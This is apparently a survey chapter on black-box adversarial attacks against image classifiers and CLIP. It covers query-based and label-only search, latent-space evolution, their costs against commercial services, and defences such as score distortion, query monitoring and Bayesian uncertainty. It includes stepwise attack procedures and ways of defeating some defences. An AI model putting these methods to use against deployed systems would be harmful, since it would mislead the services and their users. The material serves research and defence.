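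Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes whole squares of pixels. It first covers the photograph with faint vertical stripes, to which convolutional networks are especially sensitive. It then picks a square at a random position and shifts each colour in it up or down to the limit of the permitted change. It keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. The squares shrink as the search goes on, so later steps refine the broad changes made earlier.

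Square Attack remains a standard test. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implements 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks. According to *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026), that benchmark ranks Square Attack as the strongest score-based attack. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Square Attack changed ResNet-50's labels for 99.5% of ImageNet photographs within 1,000 queries, and the successful attacks took 134 queries on average.

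Reaching a particular class still takes far more queries. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) altered photographs of cats until a classifier gave "dog" more than 50%. Their attack probes a sample of pixels and blurs the estimated gradient, so that each probe also contributes to the estimate for neighbouring pixels. It took a median of 8,125 queries, or 12,870 without the blurring.

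The choice of target class strongly affects how often a search succeeds. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, found that SimBA wastes queries by lowering the correct class's score without settling on a replacement. With 10,000 updates on ResNet-50, it succeeded on 43% of photographs, compared with 70% when it committed early to the leading wrong class and 14% when it targeted a random class. Targeting the leading class would presumably also help someone who wants a fooling image for any class. The searches in the previous section had a harder task because they tried to cover every class.

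### Working from labels alone

When a classifier returns only a label, a small change to the input usually leaves the output the same. The label changes only at a decision boundary, so label-only attacks operate there.

The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts with an image that already has the wrong label and walks towards the original photograph. It proposes random steps along the boundary and rejects any that lose the wrong label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made the walk more efficient by estimating a direction from labels. *Back in Black* (2021) describes the procedure, which runs as follows:

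1. Add random noise to the photograph until its label changes.
2. Find the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the noisy image and the original, and keeping the half in which the label changes.
3. Query small random changes around that point. The ones that produce the wrong label show roughly which direction leads away from the correct class.
4. Step in that direction, and return to step 2.

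Finding the boundary precisely takes extra queries. *ADBA* (2024) avoids many of these by comparing two directions at the same approximate distance. If only one changes the label, that direction is better, and there is no need to find the boundary's exact position.

Ilyas and colleagues instead estimated gradients from a substitute for the missing score. They added random noise to an image 50 times and counted how often the label stayed the same, assuming that a label with a higher score would do so more often. Their tests show how much hiding each piece of information hindered the attacker. They attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a randomly chosen target class for each photograph, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.05. The last column uses the 2019 price of Google's vision service, $1.50 per 1,000 images.

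| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Price of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $17 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $74 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $4,050 |

Hiding the scores made this attack need over 200 times as many queries. Later label-only attacks need far fewer, so the ratio reflects the methods of 2018 more than the protection that hiding scores gives today.

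Commercial services often fall between these levels. Google Cloud Vision returned a varying number of labels with scores that were not probabilities, and Google did not publish the full set of classes. Ilyas and colleagues still produced a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. Guo and colleagues reached a 70% success rate on the same service with 5,000 queries per image, or $7.50 at the price above. Panebianco and colleagues report that vision services still commonly return scores for the top few classes, but they tested their own attack on a local classifier standing in for a remote one. The direct evidence on commercial services is from 2018 and 2019, and the query counts from 2025 and 2026 come from models the researchers ran themselves.

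### Bayesian optimisation and substitute models

Bayesian optimisation tries to learn more from each query by fitting a statistical model to all the scores so far. The model predicts the score of any new input and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The next query is an input whose predicted score is high, or uncertain enough that a high score is plausible. *GRAPE* (2026) applies this to attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and calls them a natural fit, since the goal is to succeed with as few queries as possible. Andriushchenko and colleagues judged earlier versions competitive only when the query budget was very small. That makes sense, because a few hundred scores are enough to learn something about the effect of ten numbers but very little about the effect of 150,528.

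An attacker can do most of the work on a substitute model, which can be trained on the target's answers, instead of on the target itself. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that small changes that fool one network often fool others, even those with different structures. Reaching a chosen class this way is less reliable. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on the company Clarifai's classifier that was prepared without queries, but only 18% of its images received the intended label from that classifier.

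A substitute can also guide a search that still queries the target. Panebianco and colleagues used a local model to choose which parts of a photograph to probe, which lowered the median number of queries from 9,880 to 8,125. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes more elaborate combinations, such as DifAttack, which learns from a substitute to separate what a photograph shows from what makes it adversarial, then uses queries to adjust only the adversarial part. A substitute is probably less helpful for fooling images, since most of the evolved patterns and heavily altered photographs did not transfer.

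Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* that evolutionary search needs only a way to alter candidates and compare them, so it also works on inputs for which gradients have little meaning, such as text prompts and programs.

### Without a starting image

Someone looking for a fooling image doesn't have to preserve a photograph, so they can drop several rules that other attacks follow. NES attacks clip the image after every step to keep it near the original. SimBA never uses the same direction twice, which limits the total change after T updates to √T times the step size. Square Attack allows each colour only two values, both defined by the original. Without a distance limit, pixels can take any valid value and sideways movement does much less harm. SPOOF's hill climbing is essentially random search without these rules.

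The goal is harder for a fooling image than for an altered photograph. An attack on a photograph can stop as soon as the label changes, even if the new class has a probability of only 30%. A fooling image has to reach high confidence, and its chosen class may start near zero. The first steps can then be the hardest because of the softmax. If a class has probability p, a small rise in its logit raises p by about p(1 − p) times that rise. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only 0.00001 when p is 0.001%.

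Suppose a class starts at a probability of 0.00001 (0.001%) and the service reports probabilities to four decimal places. A change that raises the class's logit by 1 increases the probability to about 0.00003, but the service reports 0.0000 both times. A gradient estimate would be zero, and in a random search the reported scores would give no reason to keep the change. The failed search for a "car" on a blue background, which never got above 0%, may have stalled for a similar reason.

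Taking the logarithm of the probability helps if the service reports enough digits. When the probability is small, its logarithm rises by almost as much as the logit, so the slope no longer vanishes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found this step essential because a well-trained classifier often gives one class nearly all of the probability.

When Ilyas and colleagues could see only the classifier's top class, they started with a photograph of the class they wanted and moved it towards the picture they wanted people to see, while keeping the label. An attacker could instead move the photograph towards static or a plain canvas. Borji's gradient-based experiments suggest this could work, since they turned photographs into coloured noise without losing the original label.

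An attacker who sees only labels cannot determine the classifier's confidence from them, whatever input the search starts from. Two classifiers can be identical except that the second multiplies all its logits by ten. They give every input the same label, but where the first has two classes at 60% and 40%, the second has them at about 98% and 2%. Label queries cannot distinguish the two classifiers, even if the attacker counts how often a label stays the same when noise is added to the input, because the count would be the same for both. The attacker can look for images far from any decision boundary and hope that the confidence is high, but checking it requires a score or outside knowledge of how the classifier turns logits into probabilities.

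### Hiding scores, altering them and watching queries

If a service returns only labels, an attacker can't use the confidence score to guide the search or to confirm that the classifier is confidently wrong. Customers who use the score, for instance to decide which images a person should check, lose it too. Hiding the score doesn't make the classifier less confident, so a fooling image made using another classifier can still cause harm if it also fools this one.

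Rounding the scores is only a partial defence, as the two-pixel example shows. With steps of 0.1 and scores rounded to one decimal place, all four probes return 0.2, so the estimated gradient is zero. With steps of 0.5, the scores are 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0, which rounding leaves unchanged, and the estimate is exactly (0.3, −0.1). Real classifiers are not linear, so larger steps give less accurate estimates, but an attacker can use them most easily when there is no photograph to preserve. Rounding probably hinders searches for fooling inputs most at the start, when the score is close to zero.

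Other defences return deliberately wrong scores. Fu and colleagues compared several of them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that WideResNet-50, a convolutional network, classifies correctly. They allowed Square Attack 2,500 queries for each photograph, and also tried three variants of the attack designed to get around the defences. The table shows the share of photographs that kept the correct label.

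| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Noise added to the input | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

Noise lowers accuracy for ordinary users by about 4 points. AAA, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2022, keeps every label but distorts the gap between the top two scores, so the reported gap can grow while the true gap shrinks. Fu and colleagues defeated AAA by alternating between searches for smaller and larger gaps whenever progress stopped. Their Dashed Line Defense breaks the relation between true and reported gaps into many short pieces, some rising and some falling, so neither strategy works reliably, but the defense has no effect on label-only attacks.

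The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* returns false scores designed to steer attackers in the wrong direction. On CIFAR-10, it cut Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99% to 31% without changing any labels. The average number of queries per success also fell, from 112 to 11, because the attack still succeeded only on the easiest photographs.

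The defence makes scores less accurate and answers take about 15% longer. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, enough to lower a true confidence of 95% to 66%. The evidence that the defence withstands adaptive attacks is also weak. On ViT-B/16, the stronger of two adaptive attacks succeeded 30% of the time, less than the 34% for the ordinary version. One of the two averaged ten answers to remove randomness, which mostly wasted queries because the defence is not random.

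None of these tests involved fooling images, and the protection may not extend to them. The Dashed Line Defense changes only the highest score. A fooling search usually starts with its chosen class far below the top, and the attacker could still see that class rise relative to the other lower-scoring classes. The defence would distort the chosen class's own score only once that score became the highest.

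A service that monitors queries keeps a record of recent images and flags customers who send many similar ones. Fu and colleagues note that this limits how many queries an attacker can make. Panebianco and colleagues add that a sudden rise in traffic can itself raise an alarm, and that long attacks may require several accounts and a more complicated way of distributing requests, which adds to the attacker's costs.

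How well monitoring works depends on what the service counts as similar and how long it keeps its records. It works less well when an attacker's queries vary more, or when the service can't connect them to one customer. A stricter rule catches more attacks but also flags honest customers who send near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames of a video. Storing and comparing the images also costs money, and customers whose pictures are private may object to it.

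## Search in the latent space of a generative model (from 2018)

A search over an image's pixels needs fewer queries when each change covers more of the picture, as with SimBA's smooth waves and Square Attack's blocks. A generative model extends this idea, because changing one number in its latent code alters a whole region of the picture, or all of it. The decoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion turns 7,056 numbers into a colour image of 336 by 336 pixels, which has 338,688 numbers, or 48 times as many.

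A random change to a code can also alter the output in a structured way. It might thicken a pen stroke or narrow a building, whereas a random change to a pixel adds a speck. This helps most with data such as sentences, which have no equivalent of faint noise. However, the attacker can reach only inputs that the generator can produce. Generators learn to imitate their training data, so searching their codes may not lead to anything far from the classifier's training data.

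### Searching near a known input

The first of these searches was designed to stay close to real data. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2018), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN together with an "inverter", a network that estimates the latent code of an existing image. They found the code of a test image, sampled random codes close to it, decoded them and queried the classifier. They sampled gradually further out until some labels changed, then kept the image with a changed label whose code was nearest to the original. The search needs only labels, so it also works on classifiers without gradients, such as random forests.

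For handwritten digits, each code had 64 numbers. The code had to move an average distance of 1.61 to fool the neural network LeNet, and 1.24 to fool a less accurate random forest. Zhao and colleagues sampled 5,000 codes for every 0.01 of distance, so searching out to 1.61 would take about 800,000 queries. A second version, which searches a wide range first and then narrows it, was about four times as fast.

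The resulting changes are easy to interpret. Fading the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet read it as a 3, and sharpening a church's roof made another classifier label it a tower. A similar search on sentences showed that Google Translate, as of October 2017, dropped the verb "eating" when it translated "People sitting in a living room eating" into German.

These inputs are close to the training data, and the classifier may be right about some of them. In a small study, people judged that 88% of the digits made to fool the random forest looked handwritten, as did 71% of those made to fool LeNet. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough move in the latent space can change what a picture shows. For example, a church with a tall, narrow, sharpened roof may deserve the label "tower".

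Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020) stretch the term "out of distribution" to cover such images. In *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, they shifted the codes of a VAE to make the runner-up class more likely. On about half of the test images, this fooled a digit classifier that had been hardened against small perturbations. They count an image as out-of-distribution whenever a person and the classifier disagree about it, which would include any ordinary error. Most of their images still look like digits or faces, so they are at most unusual.

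### Latent variable evolution

An attacker who has no particular input to preserve can search the whole latent space for the highest score. Philip Bontrager and colleagues introduced this method, latent variable evolution, in 2018 with DeepMasterPrints. These are artificial fingerprints that each match a large number of real ones, which makes them useful for getting past fingerprint scanners. The codes came from a GAN that draws fingerprints, and the search used an algorithm called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). The loop is short:

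1. Draw a batch of random codes from a cloud around a central code.
2. Decode each code into an image.
3. Query the attacked model on every image.
4. Rank the codes by the scores that the model returns.
5. Move the centre towards the best codes, adjust the shape and size of the cloud, and return to step 1.

The cloud is a multivariate normal distribution. Its covariance matrix records how widely each number in the code varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a code has two numbers, the centre is (0, 0), and the cloud is round. The algorithm draws four codes:

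| Code | Score |
|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.30 |
| (1, 1) | 0.26 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.17 |
| (−1, −2) | 0.12 |

The algorithm keeps the best two codes and moves the centre to their average, (1.5, 1). Both steps from the old centre raised both numbers. Averaging the squares and products of these steps gives variances of 2.5 and 1 and a covariance of 1.5. The old matrix had variances of 1 and a covariance of 0, so if the algorithm mixes in 20% of the new values, the variances become 1.3 and 1 and the covariance becomes 0.3. The next batch will spread out more in the diagonal direction that has just worked. The real algorithm also gives the best codes more weight and tracks the path of the centre, increasing the spread in every direction if recent moves point the same way and reducing it if they cancel out.

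These updates depend only on the ranking of the scores, so CMA-ES, unlike gradient estimation, works equally well on a probability and on its logarithm. It still fails when a service rounds all the scores in a batch to zero, because all the codes then rank equally.

The covariance matrix becomes harder to learn as codes get longer. For a code of 7,056 numbers, the matrix has almost 25 million distinct entries. The standard settings update the matrix more slowly in higher dimensions, and at that size they would replace less than 1% of the initial matrix in 18,000 rounds. A search of that length probably depends mainly on moving the centre and adjusting the overall size of the cloud.

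### One image that matches many captions

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, ran a search of the same size. They attacked CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and scores each pair by the cosine of the angle between its two vectors. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if the caption is unrelated to the image. Even well-matched pairs usually reach only about 0.3.

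They wanted a single image that would match many captions at once, so they maximised its worst match:

score(x) = the smallest similarity between image x and any caption on the list.

Suppose there are two captions. An image with similarities of 0.50 and 0.10 has the higher average, but the search ranks one with 0.28 and 0.28 above it because its minimum is higher. If the search had used the average, it could have produced images that match a few captions very well and the rest poorly.

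The captions were the titles and artists of ten famous artworks. CMA-ES proposed 31 codes in each of 18,000 rounds, and Stable Diffusion's decoder turned them into images, for about 558,000 queries in total. The resulting image is a grainy pattern that people cannot recognise. Its similarity to the ten titles is 0.32 to 0.38, and mostly 0.33. The real artworks score between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles, so the pattern scores higher than nearly all of them and about the same as *Las Meninas*. Following CLIP's gradients from a random image gave similarities of 0.54 to 0.55, so the query-based search fell far short of the highest similarity possible.

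These similarities are not confidences. If an image matches ten titles almost equally, the similarities give CLIP little basis for choosing one. The attack works on systems that choose an image for a given caption, such as image search engines. Someone could add one such image to a database and make it the top result for many searches, for instance to advertise a product or to hide pictures of a censored topic.

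Freiberger and colleagues link the weakness to the modality gap, a known tendency of CLIP to place images and captions in separate regions of its vector space. This gap could help an attacker. If each pair of the ten caption vectors had a similarity of 0.5, a vector pointing to the middle of the group would have a similarity of √0.55, or 0.74, to each caption. Real images stay in their own region and reach about 0.3, so an image whose vector lands even part of the way towards the captions can score higher than all of them. This would also explain why the attacker's images work on captions that the search never used.

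A larger test used 25 ImageNet classes as captions and about 1.4 million queries. The image from the query-based search scored higher than 97.92% of those classes' validation photographs did with their own labels. For the other 975 classes, it still scored higher than 74% of the photographs on average.

Freiberger and colleagues then tried to close part of the gap by moving each group of vectors a quarter of the way towards the other. The table shows the share of photographs that the fooling images outscored in the 25 classes.

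| How they made the image | Original CLIP | Same image, shifted CLIP | New image made against shifted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and CMA-ES | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| Gradients, from a random image | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Gradients, from a photograph | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

The shift almost completely disables existing images, but the last column is the better test because it shows what an attacker can do once the defence is in place. The attack is weaker then, but a picture that beats 39% of the genuine photographs in 25 classes could still spoil many search results.

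They also retrained CLIP to assign random noise and fooling images to a special "off-manifold" label, updating the fooling image throughout training. The retrained model gave low scores to the old image, but a new search from scratch was as successful as before. Nguyen and colleagues got the same result when they retrained digit classifiers in 2014.

Their remaining defence was a separate network that screens incoming images, which was right 99.01% of the time. But all the fooling images used to train and test it came from a gradient-based method that starts from photographs and leaves visible traces. The network may be less accurate on the grainy patterns from the latent search, or against an attacker who includes its output in the score.

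Gradient-based attacks also worked on two successors of CLIP, BLIP and SigLIP, for up to 100 captions at once. All of these results concern how well pictures match captions. The CLIP results are weak evidence either way about current assistants that discuss pictures in free text, because those assistants can describe a meaningless pattern as meaningless and don't normally return a score for every possible answer.

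### A generator trained on other data

The simplest way to get unfamiliar images from a generator is to choose one trained on different data from the classifier. In *Fooling machine learning models*, Hu and Pang (2025) used GANs that generate human or cartoon faces to attack classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for 43 kinds of traffic sign. They searched for a face that the classifier would label as, say, an airplane. They used Powell's method, which finds the best point along one direction in the latent space, then along another, and so on.

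With up to 25,000 queries per image, the average success rate was 83% to 97% on CIFAR-10 and 62% to 92% on traffic signs. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the classifier has to give every picture of a face some label. If it gave only one random face in 1,000 the label the attacker wanted, 25,000 random faces would almost certainly include such a face. The lowest success rate, 62%, rose to 97% when the attacker could use gradients, so the query-based search often missed suitable faces that existed.

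Hu and Pang counted a success whenever the label was right, regardless of confidence. Their tests against OOD detectors are more informative about confidence, because an image also had to score above a threshold that 95% of familiar images pass. The three detectors were ODIN, which adjusts the scores of an existing classifier; OE (outlier exposure), which trains the classifier to be unsure about a large collection of other images; and ATOM, which adds adversarially altered images to that training.

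| Defence | Average success on CIFAR-10 | Average success on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83–97% | 62–92% |
| ODIN | 40–59% | 10–37% |
| OE | 35–75% | 1–7% |
| ATOM | 11–34% | 0.2–3% |

OE's score is based on the classifier's confidence, so the classifier was as confident about the faces that passed as about ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, OE accepted only 0.1% to 0.2% of unfamiliar images from standard test sets, yet the attack got past it at least a third of the time. A low success rate in these tests can result from a poor search as easily as from a good defence. On traffic signs, using gradients raised the low success rates against OE to between 23% and 73%. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based attack sometimes did worse than the attack by queries. With cartoon faces and one of the classifiers, it succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 63% for the attack by queries.

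Hu and Pang also compared their method with attacks that alter the pixels of a given image. On traffic signs, the best query-based pixel attack had a success rate of 27%, compared with about 90% for the latent search. But the pixel attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, and an attacker who only wants some misclassified image has no reason to keep to that limit.

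A face is far from the training data of a traffic-sign classifier, and none of the classifier's 43 labels is correct for it. The attack therefore finds unfamiliar inputs that the classifier gets confidently wrong. They are not fooling images in the 2014 sense, though, because people can see that they are faces.

### Strange images from ordinary codes

A generator can also produce images unlike its own training data, and the obvious place to look for them is among codes of unusual length. Many GANs are trained on codes whose numbers each follow a standard normal distribution. Such a code with 512 numbers has a length close to √512, or 22.6, and almost never falls outside the range from 20 to 25. The generator has seen practically no codes of other lengths, so its training doesn't determine what it produces from them. A search can leave this range even if it isn't designed to. If CMA-ES starts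 from a random code and samples around it with a standard deviation of 1, as in the attack on CLIP, its first candidates are already about 1.4 times the usual length for such a generator.

A search may not need to leave the generator's range to find inputs far from the training data. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) chose target images of kinds a generator was not meant to produce, and used gradients to find latent codes that would reproduce them. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 produced handwritten characters, celebrities' faces and shoes, and another trained only on celebrities' faces produced a handwritten digit.

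The search also had to match the mean, variance and some higher moments of the numbers in each code to those of ordinary random numbers. With this restriction, at least 99% of the codes passed a standard statistical test for the right distribution. For the CIFAR-10 generator, the restriction raised the typical error per pixel only slightly, from about 5% to 6% of the brightness range with 512 numbers per code, and from about 9% to 10% with 100.

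The result seems less paradoxical given that the test depends only on which numbers a code contains, so shuffling them would not change the outcome. Their order greatly affects the generated image, because each position has its own effect. A code can therefore have a normal mix of numbers in an arrangement that random sampling would almost never produce, so checking codes this way doesn't guarantee familiar images.

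A generator trained on digits with coloured backgrounds failed to reproduce the targets, apparently because its training images were too uniform. Pasquini and colleagues also found that a different GAN design resisted the method even after training on CIFAR-10. They did not attack a classifier, and they chose each target image in advance. Their experiments show that some generators' latent spaces contain images far from the training data, but a search guided by a classifier's scores would still have to find them.

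People who test classifiers usually want the opposite, since a picture that makes no sense tells them little about everyday errors. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pulled codes towards the generator's average code with a method called truncation:

new code = average + ψ × (code − average).

A ψ of 1 changes nothing, and a ψ of 0.6 removes 40% of the distance to the average. Lowering ψ makes the images more realistic and less varied. In a search for digits close to a decision boundary, human reviewers accepted 11 of 25 images generated without truncation as valid digits, and 20 of 25 generated with a ψ of 0.6. The average perceptual difference between the accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17.

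The 14 rejected digits show that a search can easily produce implausible images, even with a generator designed to produce plausible ones. An attacker could presumably make the images stranger by setting ψ above 1, which pushes latent codes away from the average. However, the study searched for inputs that the classifier rates as about equally likely to belong to either of two classes, so it doesn't show how confident the classifier is on the rejected images.

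### A decoder without its prior

Stable Diffusion has a decoder that turns codes into pixels and a separate diffusion model that learns the prior, the distribution of codes that belong to coherent pictures. Freiberger and colleagues used only the decoder. It produces an image from any code, and each small patch of the image depends mainly on a few nearby numbers in the code. Without the diffusion model, nothing makes the patches fit together into a scene, which explains how the decoder could produce an unrecognisable pattern.

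Of the methods described here, this one most clearly produces fooling images. People don't recognize the patterns, and their CLIP features also seem to be unusual. Freiberger and colleagues checked the features of an image they had made by using gradients to alter a photograph. The image still looks much like the photograph, but the similarity between the two images' CLIP vectors is only 0.29. The researchers conclude that the attack depends on leaving the region of CLIP's feature space that real images occupy.

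In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept the diffusion model and got natural-looking pictures. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. They took an ImageNet photograph, reversed the last five of 20 steps to get a slightly noisy code, then removed the noise again. Before the first noise-removal step and after each one, they used the classifier's scores to nudge the code towards a wrong label. The remaining steps pulled the code back towards a natural image, smoothing out the traces of each nudge.

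With 120 queries at each of these six points, or 720 per image, the average accuracy of 11 classifiers fell from 89.4% to 12.1%. The best comparison attack, which transfers images made against other models, lowered it to 17.7%. The altered pictures remained close to real photographs according to FID, a measure of how much the statistics of two image collections differ, with a score of 59.6 compared with 57.8 for the untouched photographs.

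The most effective searches changed all the numbers in the code at once. SimBA, which changes one at a time, left the accuracy at 70.8% with the same budget. Searching without the classifier's scores was also much less effective. A label-only search in the same latent space left one classifier at 45.2% accuracy after 7,200 queries, while the score-based search reduced it to 10.3% with 720.

Chen and colleagues could also steer the diffusion model towards the classifier's second choice. This halved the classifier's remaining accuracy to 6.1%, but FID rose to 67.4 and features of the wrong class could appear in the picture. The attack produces natural pictures that the classifier mislabels. The diffusion model keeps them natural, so a search for fooling images would do better without it.

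### Collecting many mistakes

Most of these searches stop after one success. Others keep everything they find, which gives a better idea of how common the mistakes are. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, evolved codes for GANs that draw a requested class of digit or object. Their more successful score was

(1 − the gap between the two highest probabilities) + (1 − the probability of the requested class).

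When the requested class was airplane, the classifier gave a wrong label to 358,333 images, with confidence above 90% for 103,491 of them. The search produces these confident mistakes even though the first part of the formula gives higher scores when the classifier is split between two classes. A picture that the classifier correctly labels with 99% confidence scores about 0.03, one with a wrong label at 99% scores about 1, and a perfect tie between two wrong labels scores 2. Evolution therefore passes through confident mistakes on its way to the tie.

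Overall, the classifiers mislabelled 35% of the generated digits and 75% of the generated objects. A simpler local search with the same number of queries found about a fifth fewer mistakes on digits and a quarter fewer on objects. Nesmachnow and Toutouh say that people could correctly classify all the images, but nobody can have checked this for millions of images. The totals are correct only if the generator drew the class it was asked for. If it was asked for an airplane and a code led it to draw something closer to a bird, the label "bird" still counts as a successful attack. This could account for part of the high rate on objects.

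Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, tried to map whole regions of mistakes with only 650 queries. Their method fits a statistical model to the scores and uses it to predict which codes lead to errors. It then queries the predicted edges of these regions to find where they end, the interiors to collect examples, and random codes to find and correct wrong predictions.

The method used a generator to make images meant to show one class and searched for those that the classifier assigned to another, using 20 pairs of classes for each classifier. It found at least one such image for 95% of the pairs on digits and for all pairs on hardened CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. On digits, it found an average of 174 mistakes per pair. Gradient estimation found 226, but they were much more alike. Bayesian optimisation found its first mistake sooner, after an average of 36 queries instead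 of 164.

Purely random codes did surprisingly well. Within 650 queries, they produced at least one mistake for 26% of the pairs on digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 55% on ImageNet. The success rate of any latent search should be compared with a random baseline like this, especially when the search can use tens of thousands of queries.

Like the truncated test images, these come from a limited part of the latent space. Gibson and colleagues kept each number in the code within a fixed distance of its average, aiming to produce natural images. This limit still allows codes unusually far from the centre. If each of 100 numbers may be up to two standard deviations from its average, a code can be up to 20 units from the centre, while ordinary random codes are about 10 units away.

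The score is the gap between the logit of the wrong class and the highest other logit, and any gap above zero counts as a mistake. Raising that threshold could restrict the search to confident mistakes. With ten classes, a gap of 6.8 guarantees at least 99% confidence, because each of the nine other classes then has at most e^−6.8 times the probability of the top one. With 1,000 classes, the gap would have to be about 11.5.

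A collection of mistakes can also show which features a classifier relies on. When Gibson and colleagues searched for generated stingrays that the classifier would label "great white shark", every image they found showed open ocean, and the classifier didn't need a shark's physical features to assign the label. The evolved starfish of 2014 had worked in much the same way.

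## Bayesian uncertainty as a defence and its gaps (from 2017)

The searches described so far succeed because a classifier can be confident on inputs far from its training data. One possible defence is to compare the predictions of many versions of the classifier, each of which fits the training data, and to distrust a prediction when they disagree. The versions should agree near the training images because they learned the same labels. Elsewhere, training doesn't force them to agree, so one version may label a patch of static "fountain" with 99% confidence while another labels it "safety pin", also with high confidence. Averaging their predicted probabilities gives a less confident prediction than either version gives alone.

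### Many networks in place of one

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all possible weights. This distribution starts as a prior, which describes how plausible different weights are before training. The training data update the prior to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the labels. The network classifies an input by averaging the class probabilities over the posterior.

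Nobody can compute this average exactly for a deep network, so researchers average over networks sampled from an approximate posterior. The most trusted sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), moves through the space of weights and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) puts HMC's practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights, far fewer than most image classifiers have.

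Monte Carlo dropout takes much less computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. If the user leaves it on after training, each pass uses a different selection and gives a slightly different answer. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, averaged 20 such passes per photograph. Their paper came out a few months before Gal and Smith's, which defined adversarial examples to include unfamiliar inputs.

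A deep ensemble is a small set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Training it takes several times as much computation as training one network, but it usually does better than dropout on unfamiliar inputs, according to the earlier comparisons that *VOLTA* (2026) reviews. To explain the difference, *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) cites Durasov and colleagues, who found that dropout's predictions are highly correlated with one another. This is plausible because dropout's predictions come from versions of one trained network that share most of its weights.

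### Measuring disagreement

The usual measure of disagreement is the mutual information between the weights and the label. It is the amount that learning the input's true label would be expected to tell us about which weights are right. In practice it is a difference between two entropies:

mutual information = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p ln p, summed over the classes and measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and with two classes it reaches its maximum of 0.693 at an even split. Take two sampled networks that each give a probability for "cat", with "dog" as the only alternative:

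| Network A | Network B | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

In the top row, the two networks confidently predict different classes, so the score is high. In the bottom row, both networks predict 50%. The average is 50% in both rows, but the bottom row's score is zero because the networks agree.

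Smith and Gal checked this distinction by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives two overlaid digits, which resemble nothing in the training data. Averaging the latent codes of an autoencoder and decoding the result gives a believable digit that could be read either way. The entropy of the averaged prediction was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information rose clearly only for the pixel blends.

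### A theorem about idealised networks

Gal and Smith proved that a classifier satisfying two conditions has no adversarial examples, whether confident answers far from the data or confident changes of label after a perturbation. They work with two classes and keep 90% as the threshold for a confident prediction.

One condition is that the model must be invariant to changes that never alter an image's correct label, so shifting a digit sideways, for example, must not change the output. The model must also assign a probability of exactly 1 to the right class for every training image. A model that meets both conditions behaves as though it had trained on every shifted copy of every training image.

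The other condition is that uncertainty, measured by mutual information, must exceed 0.325 nats (the entropy of a 90/10 split) everywhere outside a set of balls, one around each training image and each of its transformed copies.

The proof is short:

1. At a training image the correct class has probability 1. The output changes continuously with the input, so there is a ball around the image in which that probability stays above 0.9. These are the balls in the uncertainty condition.
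2. Inside a ball, a perturbation therefore can't produce a different label.
3. Outside the balls, the mutual information is above 0.325. The entropy of the averaged prediction is never smaller than the mutual information, so it is above 0.325 too.
4. With two classes, an entropy above 0.325 means that both probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The model isn't confident of anything there.

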